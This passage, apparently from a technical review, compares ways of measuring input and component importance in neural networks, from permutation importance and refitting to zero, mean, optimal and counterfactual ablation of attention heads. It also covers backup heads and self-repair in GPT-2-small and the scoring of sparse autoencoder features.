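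The rescaled value depends on how you shuffle "all the inputs" in stage 4. You can shuffle whole rows, which preserves the correlation between X1 and X2, or shuffle each column separately, which destroys it. Messner uses the dalex software, whose tutorial, *Step 6. Variable-importance*, describes the baseline as the loss after permuting all variables. Both that description and Messner's own fit either method.

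| f² of X1 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted without X1 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Frozen, X1 set to its mean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen, X1 shuffled | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Shuffled and rescaled, whole rows | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shuffled and rescaled, separate columns | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.18 |
| *f² of X1 and X2 together* | *2.00* | *3.80* | *0.20* |

With independent inputs, the rescaling gives the refitted value of 1.00. At ρ = 0.9, it corrects only the doubling, and the result is still 5.3 times the refitted value. Shuffling the inputs separately gives nearly seven times the refitted value at ρ = 0.9, though it happens to come close to the refitted value at ρ = −0.9. Shuffling whole rows makes the f² of X1 at ρ = −0.9 five times the f² of both inputs together, whereas a refitted f² for one input can't exceed the refitted f² for both.

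Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove the general result for linear regression. Shuffling an input raises the squared error by twice its squared coefficient times its variance. Refitting without the input raises the error by its LOCO, which is its squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other inputs cannot predict. For two inputs with correlation ρ, half the first increase divided by the second is 1 / (1 − ρ²). Statisticians call this the variance inflation factor, because correlation increases the sampling variance of a coefficient by the same factor. It is 5.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 50 at ρ = 0.99. With more inputs, the share of the input's variance that all the others predict replaces ρ².

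If the network is close to linear, the income effect of 0.116 stays above Cohen's threshold of 0.02 after refitting unless the other 158 inputs predict more than roughly 83% of the variance in the income answer. For health, the figure is roughly 75%. The other questions seem unlikely to predict a single answer that well, though with 158 of them it is not impossible. Income and health probably each contribute something the other inputs don't, but their effect sizes are upper estimates.

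### Dependence on the particular network

When inputs are nearly interchangeable, the rescaled f² also depends on which solution training happens to find. For the same model at ρ = 0.99, one network might predict X1 + X2, a second 2·X1 and a third 2·X2. Their errors are 1, 1.02 and 1.02, so they are about equally good in practice. When stage 4 shuffles whole rows, Messner's method gives X1 an f² of 1.00 in the first network, 3.88 in the second and 0 in the third. Refitting the best model without X1 gives an f² of 0.02.

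This is a serious weakness for Messner's purpose of testing hypotheses about people or physical forces, because the answer should not vary between equally accurate networks. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions one response from earlier work, which is to compute an input's importance across all nearly optimal models. Someone who wants to know what a particular network relies on has less reason to object, because the second network does depend on X1 and not on X2.

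That reading depends on the network giving sensible predictions for shuffled data, which contain combinations of inputs that were absent from training. Hooker and Mentch tested this with ten inputs. The first five had the same coefficient, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. For networks with 20 hidden nodes, shuffling ranked the two correlated inputs above the other three, and often above an input with a coefficient 20% larger. For linear regressions, the ranking agreed with the coefficients. Hooker and Mentch also trained 100 networks on a simpler dataset with two correlated inputs. The networks' predictions varied much more in regions without data, and Hooker and Mentch suggest that this variation increases the apparent importance of the correlated inputs.

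Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-input test with networks that reached an R² of about 0.99. The shuffling importance of the two correlated inputs stayed close to its value for independent inputs, so extrapolation added little to it. The shuffling importance was still about five times too high as a measure of unique contribution. With the noise variance of 0.01, half the shuffling importance converts to an f² of about 8.3, while the correct value is about 1.7.

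A less well-behaved model can do far worse when an input is shuffled. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to a dataset of 506 housing areas near Boston, with an R² of about 0.92. Shuffling one input, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220. House values in the dataset have a variance of only 84.3, so predicting the average for every area would have been much more accurate than using the model with that input shuffled. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the error rose by 0.72.

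### Limits that Messner acknowledges

Messner says that shuffling is not necessarily equivalent to leaving an input out, and that results vary slightly between runs because the shuffles are random. The method does not handle networks with a negative R², which predict worse than the mean outcome would, though Messner sees no point in testing hypotheses with such a network.

The paper also leaves interactions within groups of inputs to future work. Messner is optimistic about collinearity, arguing that deep networks have a redundant architecture, so they can learn that inputs are similar and still predict well. The three networks above do all predict well, but they give X1 completely different f² values. The dalex tutorial warns that correlated variables need careful analysis and suggests shuffling groups of them together. In the two-input example, shuffling both inputs as whole rows makes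 the rescaled f² equal to the global f² (3.80 at ρ = 0.9), and refitting gives the same value.

### Alternatives without retraining

Du and colleagues showed that random draws can replace refitting if they fit the other values in the row, and this approach also suits a trained network. To produce such draws, Borgonovo and colleagues convert each input to a normal distribution and predict the input of interest from the others. They then shuffle only the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and undo the conversion.

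Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new data follow the original distribution if the inputs are jointly normal after the conversion. In their ten-input test, the restricted values for neural networks came close to the correct ones. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) proposes a similar estimator of the total Sobol' index, called Sobol-CPI, and proves results that hold for any method of drawing the substitute values. Both approaches need an extra model for each input, which means 159 extra models for the well-being survey.

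*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026) uses no extra models. Its conditional score is the median rise in loss across test examples when one continuous input is set to its training-data average and the others keep their true values. The score comes with an exact significance test and a confidence interval. In ten trials with a network of 19 inputs, 12 of them relevant and two of those correlated at 0.85, the test identified every relevant input and no irrelevant ones each time. It also ran four times faster than ordinary shuffling. Unlike Messner's method, *AICO* measures the loss only on data that the network did not see in training.

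Messner's paper presents the score as an input's incremental contribution given the others, and lists its stability under correlation as an advantage over LOCO. That stability is a drawback if the score is used in place of local f². In the two-input example, the median rise is about 0.3 at every ρ, while the refitted f² falls from 1 to 0.19 as ρ increases from 0 to 0.9. At ρ = 0.9, the frozen network predicts X2 when X1 is masked, whereas the best model without X1 would predict 1.9·X2. Giesecke and colleagues note that masking approximates removal only when these two predictions are close.

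The median also differs from an average. If an input has a very large effect on one example in ten and none on the rest, its median effect is about zero, though its f² may be large.

Mean replacement also works further inside a network. In *Ranking Feature-Block Importance in Artificial Multiblock Neural Networks* (2022), Jenul, Schrunner and colleagues studied networks that process each group of inputs in a separate branch before combining the branches. To remove a group, they replaced its branch's activations at the point of combination with their averages over the training data. They then compared the network's altered output with its original output, and gave the group a higher score the less information the two shared. This score stays between 0 and 1 however accurate the network is, but it depends on how finely one divides the outputs into bins, and it does not measure squared error.

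## Replacing an attention head's output with a constant

In 2024, Li and Janson compared six kinds of ablation on a task that interpretability researchers had studied closely in the small language model GPT-2-small. The measured damage varied severalfold depending on the replacement value.

### The name task

The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". GPT-2-small does this with 92% accuracy, according to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a network responsible for a task. Earlier researchers traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads that form a circuit, which is a subset of components that is enough to perform the task.

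Li and Janson ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 blocks of neurons, one at a time, and compared the ablated network's next-word probabilities with the intact network's. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as the ablated network gives less probability to the words that the intact network favoured. The ablation loss gap is the ablated network's average loss minus the intact network's. Because the loss is measured against the intact network's own output, the intact network has a loss of 0 and the gap equals the average divergence.

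An attention head adds its output to the residual stream, so zero ablation is equivalent to removing the head from the network, and mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a fixed vector (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*). But zero is an arbitrary value for the later layers, whose weights were trained with the head in place.

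### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement does harm. Deletion removes the information the feature carried about the current input, and spoofing inserts false information.

Suppose a network has two equally common inputs. It outputs 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and it can distinguish them only through feature A. Without the information in A, the best it can do is output 0.5 every time, for a squared error of 0.25. If the experimenter instead gives A the value it has on the other input, the output is wrong by 1, and the squared error is 1. Resample ablation draws the other input's value half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5, and losing the information in A accounts for only half of that. Li and Janson use a similar example with probabilities, in which the swapped value makes the loss infinite.

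Spoofing also includes replacements that match no input at all, because they conflict with what the other features convey.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts these effects on a numerical scale. The researchers gave four language models pairs of true and false statements and asked for a verdict. On their scale, a feature has a dose of +1 at its normal value, 0 at the midpoint between its values on the two statements, and −1 at its value on the opposite statement. If a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, zero ablation gives the true statement a dose of −3, three times as far on the "false" side of the midpoint as the false statement itself. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on average, but not for each pair. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the data, rather than the experimenter, determine the dose.

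### The best constant

Li and Janson developed optimal ablation to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. The method replaces the feature with the constant that minimises the ablated network's average loss. The experimenter starts from the feature's mean and adjusts the constant by gradient descent.

No replacement that is independent of the input can give a smaller gap than the optimal constant. For constants this is true by definition. The expected loss from a random replacement, such as a value from another input, is an average of the losses that its possible values would produce as constants, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Li and Janson infer that any excess over the optimal gap must come from spoofing, because the optimal constant raises the loss less while also giving the network no information about the input.

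If the output is linear in the feature and the loss is squared error, the best constant is the mean. In a nonlinear network, the mean can be a poor choice. Suppose A is 1 or −1, equally often and independently of everything else, and the network computes A² + X2. The mean of A is 0, a value A never takes, and setting A to 0 makes every output too low by 1, while setting it to 1 changes nothing. The output is the same for both values of A, so A's measured contribution should be 0, as it is under optimal ablation but not under mean ablation.

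The comparison on the name task also includes counterfactual ablation, which sets the component to the value it takes when the names in the sentence are replaced with other, randomly chosen names. Counterfactual mean ablation sets it to the average value over such sentences.

| Replacement | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Average gap |
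|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 | 0.0412 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 | 0.0035 |

By Li and Janson's argument, spoofing accounts for about two thirds of the median component's gap under mean ablation and almost nine tenths under zero ablation. The averages differ even more than the medians, with the average gap under mean ablation more than eleven times that under optimal ablation. This suggests that a few components with large gaps account for much of the disagreement.

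The rank correlations measure how similarly the methods order the components. Li and Janson regard counterfactual ablation as the best of the earlier methods, because changing only the names leaves the rest of the sentence consistent, and optimal ablation agrees with it most closely. This is some evidence for optimal ablation, but counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard, partly because its replacement value still carries information about the sentence. In tests on the much larger model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that counterfactual ablation lowered accuracy more than zero or mean ablation did, which the paper attributes to values from the alternative input pushing the model toward the wrong answer.

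Later tests have not shown a general advantage for optimal ablation. *MIB* searched for circuits using several replacement methods and scored each circuit by how far its behaviour departs from the full network's, with 0 as the best score. On GPT-2-small's name task, circuits scored 0.30 when found with optimal ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation, and 0.03 with counterfactual ablation. *MIB* describes counterfactual ablation's win as expected, because the benchmark's evaluation also uses that method. The near tie between optimal and mean ablation is harder to explain, although *MIB* estimated the optimal constants with a procedure that takes less compute than the one Li and Janson prefer.

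The optimal gap can also be misleadingly small if the best constant activates a mechanism that the network does not normally use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely for complex tasks. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant, Han and colleagues constructed small networks in which an intervention produces the expected behaviour through a hidden pathway of this kind. They also show that common interventions on real networks move activations away from their natural distribution. Such a shift is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason.

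### Splitting the damage

With squared error, one can separate what f² would count from the rest of the ablation damage. Let M be the network's output, reduced to a single number, and let Z be the remaining features, meaning everything that the ablated network's output depends on. Call that output h(Z). Let m(Z) be the best possible prediction of M from Z, which is the average of M over all inputs with the same Z. Then

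M − h(Z) = [M − m(Z)] + [m(Z) − h(Z)]

For any given Z, the first bracket averages 0 and the second is fixed, so their product averages 0. Squaring both sides and averaging over the inputs gives

E[(M − h(Z))²] = E[Var(M | Z)] + E[(m(Z) − h(Z))²]

The left side is the damage from ablation. The first term on the right is the part of the output's variance that the remaining features cannot predict. The second is the squared distance between the ablated network and the best predictor based on those features.

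Incremental R² measures only the first term, E[Var(M | Z)], as a share of the variance of M. The intact network reproduces its own output exactly, so the full model's R² is 1, and the reduced model's R² is lower by that share. Hart and Gremaud (2018) prove in *An approximation theoretic perspective of the Sobol' indices with dependent variables* that, for any function with a finite variance, replacing a variable with a constant, or with any function of the other variables, cannot produce a smaller error than the first term.

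The two-predictor example shows how large the second term can be. Without the noise, M = X1 + X2, where X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9. X1 now has a mean of 3 so that zero and mean ablation differ.

| Replacement for X1 | Unpredictable part | Squared distance | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.19 | 9.81 | 10 |
| Value from another input | 0.19 | 1.81 | 2 |
| Mean (the optimal constant here) | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1 |
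| Prediction of X1 from X2 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |

Optimal ablation avoids the extra damage from a badly chosen value, but its total is still more than five times the unpredictable part, a ratio equal to the variance inflation factor. The remaining 0.81 exists because the frozen network does not use X2 to make up for X1. Li and Janson would count this as damage, while local f² leaves it out. Hart and Gremaud advise against the plain mean and recommend the replacement in the last row because that replacement uses the correlation between X1 and X2. It isn't a total ablation in Li and Janson's sense, since the predicted value carries information about the current input.

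Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, derive a more general version of this split. What they call intrinsic importance is LOCO in Verdinelli and Wasserman's sense, which compares the best possible predictors. Extrinsic importance compares two fitted models instead. Under squared error,

extrinsic − intrinsic = D²(reduced) − D²(full)

where D² is the average squared distance between a fitted model and the best predictor from the same features. Zhao and Williamson have ordinary statistical models in mind, but the identity also holds when an ablated network plays the part of the reduced model. If the outcome is the network's own output, D²(full) is 0, and the identity becomes the split above. If the outcome is the true label, D²(full) is positive and may exceed the other terms. This is how removing a harmful feature can lower the error and make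 f² negative.

In one of their simulations, a feature helps to predict a yes-or-no outcome and has an intrinsic importance of 0.071. A logistic regression, which has the right form for these data, also gives an extrinsic importance of 0.071, but a linear regression gives 0.057. By the identity, the linear model with the feature must be further from the best predictor for its inputs than the linear model without the feature is.

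Zhao and Williamson prove that the two kinds of importance converge if both fitted models approach their best predictors fast enough as the dataset grows. A frozen network does not meet this condition, because nobody refits it after the ablation. More data make the estimate of the ablation gap more precise but do not bring the ablated network closer to the best predictor.

### When the full model explains everything

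When the outcome is the network's own output, the denominator of f² is zero. A feature whose removal changes nothing has an f² of 0/0. Any other feature has an infinite f², so a head that changes the output slightly gets the same value as one that determines it completely.

The simplest remedy is to report the numerator, incremental R², without dividing it. For a function's own output, this is the total Sobol' index, which *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) defines for dependent as well as independent inputs. It lies between 0 and 1 when the reduced model is the best predictor. The damage from ablating a frozen network, divided by the output's variance, has no upper limit. For example, if X1 and X2 each have variance 1 and their correlation is −0.9, then M = X1 + X2 has a variance of only 0.2, but mean ablation of X1 causes damage of 1, five times that variance.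 Removing the denominator also doesn't solve the problem of collinearity.

Another remedy is to use the true labels as the outcome. The network then has some error, so f² is finite, but it measures the head's contribution to accuracy rather than to the network's output. Li and Janson describe a model that computes a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise that changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. The step that adds the noise helps explain the model's output but doesn't affect its accuracy. Labels also give less information per example, because a text usually shows only one continuation of a passage, whereas the network's output contains a probability for every possible next token. With labels, f² still grows without bound as the network's error approaches 0.

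A third option is the relative rise in loss. With squared error against the labels, this is f² itself. But language models train on log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The relative rise is misleading for this loss. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the loss, while a rise from 3.0 to 3.1 adds only 3%, but in both cases the probability of the correct token has typically fallen by about 10%.

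The absolute rise in log loss is a better counterpart of f². In a regression with normally distributed errors, where each model estimates its own error variance, dropping a block raises the average log loss by

L = ½ · log(1 + f²)

so f² = exp(2L) − 1. One can apply this conversion to the ablation loss gap, because the KL divergence equals the rise in log loss that one would see if the correct tokens were random draws from the intact network's own probabilities. The zero in the denominator disappears because even the intact network cannot predict random draws perfectly. If Li and Janson's gaps are in natural-log units, their averages convert to about 0.007 for optimal ablation, 0.084 for mean ablation and 0.124 for zero ablation. The first is well below Cohen's mark for a small effect, and the last is close to his mark for a medium one. The conversion is only an analogy, since next-word probabilities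 are not normal distributions, but it shows that the choice of replacement alone could change the label.

*MIB* avoids the problem by dividing by a different quantity. It takes the difference between the network's scores for two possible answers and rescales it to be 0 when every component is ablated and 1 when the network is intact. With one head ablated, the rescaled difference might be 0.9, a loss of a tenth of the full effect. The result depends on how the experimenter ablates the other components, and because the method averages scores instead of squared errors, increases on some inputs can cancel decreases on others.

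For explaining a particular network, the ablation damage divided by the output's variance seems the safest of these measures. It needs no labels, it doesn't become very large just because the network is accurate, and a value above 1 is a useful sign that the ablated network does worse than a constant prediction would.

### Features that other features determine

For every attention head, the unpredictable part of the split is exactly zero. Z has to include everything the ablated network still uses, including the residual stream from which the head computed its output, because that stream continues to later layers. The whole stream at that point is enough to recompute the head's output, and from that the network's output. The entire ablation gap, measured in squared error, is therefore distance from the best predictor.

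Suppose an early activation E feeds a head, the head outputs 2E, and the network's final output equals the head's output. Mean ablation of the head makes the final output constant, which removes all of its variance. But E predicts the final output perfectly, so adding the head to a regression that already contains E gives an incremental R² of 0, even though the head is the only route from E to the output.

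Leaving the earlier layers out of A does not fully solve this. Li and Janson note that the other neurons in a layer usually come close to determining any given neuron in it. Later features cause the same trouble. If a later component copies the head's output, then a regression with both of them gives the head no unique share. (A small ablation gap can have yet another cause, since other heads may take over when one is missing.)

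Overlap between features can also make a reduced model lose more than the analyst meant to remove. Zhao and Williamson simulated three groups of features that have many useful features in common. One of their methods averages over models fitted to random selections of groups. To estimate the effect of dropping a group, it uses the models that contain none of that group's features. Any model with one of the three groups contains features of the other two, so the method in effect dropped all three. It gave each group an importance of 0.080, while refitting with only one group removed gave 0.052 to 0.054.

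An analyst can still obtain a nonzero f² for a head by restricting the reduced model. One way is to use a linear regression, which can give the head a higher f² than a flexible model would, as in the earlier example where one predictor was the square of the other. Another is to describe each head by one number, such as how much it raises the score of "John" relative to "Mary", and leave earlier activations out of A. The numbers for the other heads will then usually not predict all of the variation. In both cases, the head's f² depends on what the analyst withheld from the reduced model as well as on what the head does.

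## Attention heads that take over when others are removed

In the name task, a few attention heads near the end of GPT-2-small copy the right name into the output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified three main ones in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues removed all three and measured the logit margin, which is the right name's logit minus the other name's. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. The intact network's average margin is 2.57, which makes the right name about 13 times as probable as the other. Removing the three heads lowers the margin by only 0.28.

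Eight other heads, the backups, make up for much of the loss. Removing only these eight lowers the margin by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads together lowers it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing each head separately (0.67).

### Direct and total effects

Wang and colleagues found the backups while checking that they had not missed any name-copying heads. They removed the main heads with mean ablation, and to their surprise the margin fell by only 5%. They identified the eight heads with the most direct influence on the output after the removal and labelled them backups. Four of these closely resembled the main heads, and the others were more varied. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups arose from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

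McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. The direct effect of altering a component is the change in the output when every other component keeps its original value. The total effect, which ablation measures, also includes the responses of later components. In the model's middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

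In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 logits but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in many heads, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Possibly 30% of it comes from the final normalisation step. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, and normalisation then amplifies what is left.

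Self-repair does some of the work of refitting, but nothing adjusts the remaining heads to minimise the error, and they sometimes overcorrect.

Removing the main heads from GPT-2-small barely changes the margin, but it greatly changes the other heads' direct effects. In the intact network, the main heads directly add 2.52 to the margin, the backups add 0.57, and the other 133 heads together subtract 0.77. After the main heads are removed, the backups add 1.68 and the others add 0.39. The eight known backups therefore supply 1.11 of the compensation, only about half, and the other heads supply 1.17. Much of the other heads' share probably comes from two heads that normally lower the right name's logit. Ahmad and colleagues found that one of these two responds to the main heads' signal seven times as strongly as any other head they tested.

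### Measuring a head's effect twice

To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's ablation effect with the main heads present and again with them removed. If z stands for the network's logits for all 50,257 tokens, S for the main heads and u for the head under study, the two effects are

effect of u with S present = z(intact) − z(without u)

effect of u with S removed = z(without S) − z(without S and u)

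The score is the size of the second effect minus the size of the first. A backup head should score high, and a head whose effect is the same size in both conditions should score zero.

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact network's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no effect, as it should, because the probabilities don't change. For small changes, this size is about twice the KL divergence. Since f² is also about twice a small rise in log loss, the size is about equal to f². The score is therefore roughly a head's f² with the main heads removed minus its f² with them present, as long as removing them doesn't change the probabilities much.

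### What the intact network can hide

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are undetectable from a head's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact network. Let q be 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are removed, and let b be the backup's activation. Suppose the network multiplies its contribution to the right answer by

q + (1 − q)·b

When q is 1, the expression equals 1 whatever b is. Neither zeroing b nor adjusting it slightly changes the result, so the backup looks like a head with no influence on the output. When q is 0, the expression equals b, and the backup supplies the whole contribution.

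The proof covers only information about each head taken separately. It does not show whether a backup head can be identified in the intact network by its relation to the main heads.

A second result describes what the comparison measures. The interaction between two heads is the effect of removing both minus the sum of their separate effects. For a larger group, it is what remains after one also subtracts the interactions within all the smaller groups. Gong and colleagues show that

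effect of u with S removed = effect of u with S present + all interactions between u and members of S

With three main heads, the last term is the sum of seven interactions: three with one main head, three with two, and one with all three. Removing the main heads together gives this sum without measuring each interaction. For 141 candidate heads, the method takes 283 evaluations, whereas computing only the pairwise interactions takes 567. But the sum does not show which interactions matter, and interactions in opposite directions can cancel.

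Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove the related result that heads' individual scores need not predict the effect of ablating the heads together. In their test on the name task, ablating all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7. In a refitted regression, removing a whole set of predictors cannot lower R² by less than removing only some of them, as measured on the data used for fitting.

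### Finding the known backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads by several scores and checked where the eight known backup heads ranked. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a random non-backup head, so random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

| Score | State of the network | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | intact | 0.665 |
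| Single ablation | main heads removed | 0.758 |
| Difference between the two ablation effects | both | 0.941 |
| Ratio of the two ablation effects | both | 0.984 |

The comparison between the two states matters most. Measuring only after the removal also picks out heads that were important all along.

Only eight of the 141 heads are backups, so the difference score can have an AUC of 0.941 and still rank many other heads above some of the backups. Its top eight heads include four backups, and its top 20 include about six. Part of the gap between the difference score and single ablation comes from the choice of replacement value. Gong and colleagues use zero ablation by default, and switching to mean ablation raises the AUC of single ablation from 0.603 to 0.753 and that of the difference score from 0.941 to 0.974.

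The test may also be circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads by their behaviour after the main heads were removed. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set of five heads, using only measurements from the intact network. Their score reached an AUC of 0.983 on this set, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

They also tested whether removing other heads with a comparable effect would reveal the backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to task performance and size of the change in the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of 0.40, which is below chance, so the method depends on removing the main heads.

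### Evidence from other models

Nobody has labelled backup heads in other models, so Gong and colleagues tested eight of them indirectly. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads, which help it continue a repeated sequence, along with the ten heads that their score ranked highest. Across the eight models, this did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing the same induction heads along with ten random heads.

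This is weak evidence for backup heads, because any head that matters for repeated sequences does well on the test, whether or not it is dormant. The best gradient-based score from the intact network did about as well as the conditional score, with an average ratio of 6.9 against 6.7. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that other heads do not compensate for lost induction heads.

Gong and colleagues also measured repair directly in GPT-2-small. They removed a main group of heads, held another head at the output it had in the intact model, and recorded the further loss. Across four groups of heads, including the name-copying ones, the average rank correlation between their score and this repair was only 0.12.

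Some behaviours may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the main circuit for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, from four models and then searching for backup circuits. The search found almost nothing, though it could have missed a more diffuse backup.

### How f² depends on what is in A

In Cohen's terms, the backups are the block B, and the question is whether the main heads belong in A. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every prompt's margin falls by the average amount. The squared distance from the intact margin is then 0.09 without the backups, 0.08 without the main heads and 1.69 without either. Dropping the backups therefore adds 0.09 to the squared error if A includes the main heads, and 1.61 if it does not, which is 18 times as much. (The f² itself is infinite in the first case, because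 the intact network's error is zero.)

Self-repair accounts for only part of this increase, because squaring makes a second loss count for more than the first. If the two groups' effects were additive, the joint drop would be 0.58, and the backups' share of the squared error would still almost triple, from 0.09 to 0.26. Gong and colleagues avoid this effect of squaring by measuring the second effect from the network that already lacks the main heads, so purely additive effects give a score of zero.

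Removing features from A can also make a block less important. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts connections inside language models by how they combine. In an OR gate, removing one connection has little effect while another remains, as with the main heads and their backups. In an AND gate, removing one connection does about as much damage as removing both, so removing the second has almost no effect once the first is gone.

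### Backups and collinearity

Collinearity can produce the same pattern. In the two-predictor regression, the f² of X2 jumps from 0.0199 to 3.88 once X1 is removed. But X2 compensates for the loss of X1 only when the regression is refitted, so collinearity does not mask X1's contribution if X1 is ablated with the coefficients frozen. A backup head can mask the main head's contribution even with every weight frozen, because the backup's output changes when the main head is removed.

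A dormant backup also does not have to correlate with the heads it replaces. In Gong and colleagues' proof, the backup's activation is constant, so it correlates with nothing. If an analyst records activations in the intact network and regresses the output on them, the backup has an f² of 0, even after the analyst drops the main heads from the regression. If the backup were collinear with the main heads, dropping them would reveal its importance. To detect the constant backup, the analyst has to run the network without the main heads and then zero the backup. Mean ablation would still miss it, because a constant equals its own mean.

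The backups in GPT-2-small, however, correlate with the main heads. Ranking heads by how closely their output strength follows that of the main heads identifies the backups with an AUC of 0.93, without any ablation. Some of that AUC reflects depth, since all eight backups are in the last three layers. Within those layers, the AUC falls to 0.78 for the correlation score, compared with 0.91 for the conditional score. A low f² for one of these backups in a regression on recorded activations could therefore be due to ordinary collinearity as well as dormancy.

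### Does a dormant head contribute?

On one reading, a dormant head contributes nothing to the intact network, so the backups' small f² is correct. Removing all eight backups reduces the margin by only 12%, and the main heads are never missing in normal use. Rushing and Nanda suspect that some apparent repair is only a side effect of the unnatural states that ablation creates, as the repair from normalisation is.

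By the same standard, the main heads would also be unimportant, since removing them reduces the margin by only 11%. Yet they directly contribute 2.52 of the margin, and removing both groups halves it. Each small value correctly describes what the network loses when one group is removed and the other still runs, but neither shows which heads produce the answer.

The other reading is that the backups help the network sustain the behaviour. They are partly active in the intact network, where they directly add 0.57 to the margin, and Rushing and Nanda report that they also copy names in other kinds of text.

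Ahmad and colleagues ask whether ablation switches compensating heads on or only reveals a response they already had. They changed the signal from two of the main heads in steps, from its normal value to its opposite. If the compensating heads switched on, they would show no response up to some point and then a sudden one. Seven of the ten later heads tested instead responded nearly linearly, contributing more as the signal weakened. One of the seven is the third main head, which makes the distinction between main heads and backups less clear. The result counts against a sudden switch, but the test cannot rule out a gentle curve.

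Gong and colleagues' own data fit this account. When they reduced the main heads' output in four equal steps, the average effect of removing a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The two papers report different results for some heads. Gong and colleagues use head 6 in layer 10 as their example of a backup, because its direct contribution triples from 0.07 to 0.21 when the main heads are removed. Ahmad and colleagues, who used a different intervention, found no measurable response in that head.

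The first reading is right about the normal operation of a perfectly dormant head, which does nothing unless something else fails. The second reading has better support for the backup heads in GPT-2-small, because they contribute a little all the time and respond continuously to the main heads.

The distinction matters most to someone who wants to remove a behaviour from a network. Deleting only the three main heads would leave most of the behaviour in place because the backup heads would take over, even though the main heads' large direct effect may suggest otherwise. To find the backup heads, the analyst has to know which heads are the main ones and measure f² again with those left out of A. Gong and colleagues take the set of main heads as given and treat finding it as a separate problem. GPT-2-small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads.

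## Sparse autoencoder features ranked by regression and tested by intervention

GPT-2-small has 144 attention heads, but a typical sparse autoencoder (SAE) for just one of its layers has 24,576 features. Researchers therefore often run the network on many prompts, record the activations, and rank the features by how closely they follow some behaviour. They then ablate the top few, or steer with them by adding a feature's direction to the network's activations. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) asked whether scores computed from recorded activations predict what happens when someone changes a feature.

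### The experiment

Guo and colleagues studied GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using an existing SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, finding antonyms, adding numbers, and the name task from the attention-head studies. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to evaluate them.

The outcome is the log-probability the network gives to the correct answer. Most of the analysis compares only prompts in the same group, meaning those with the same task, answer and length. If all of a task's prompts are pooled instead, differences between groups typically make up 63% to 82% of a feature's regression coefficient. An f² computed from pooled prompts could also reflect these differences.

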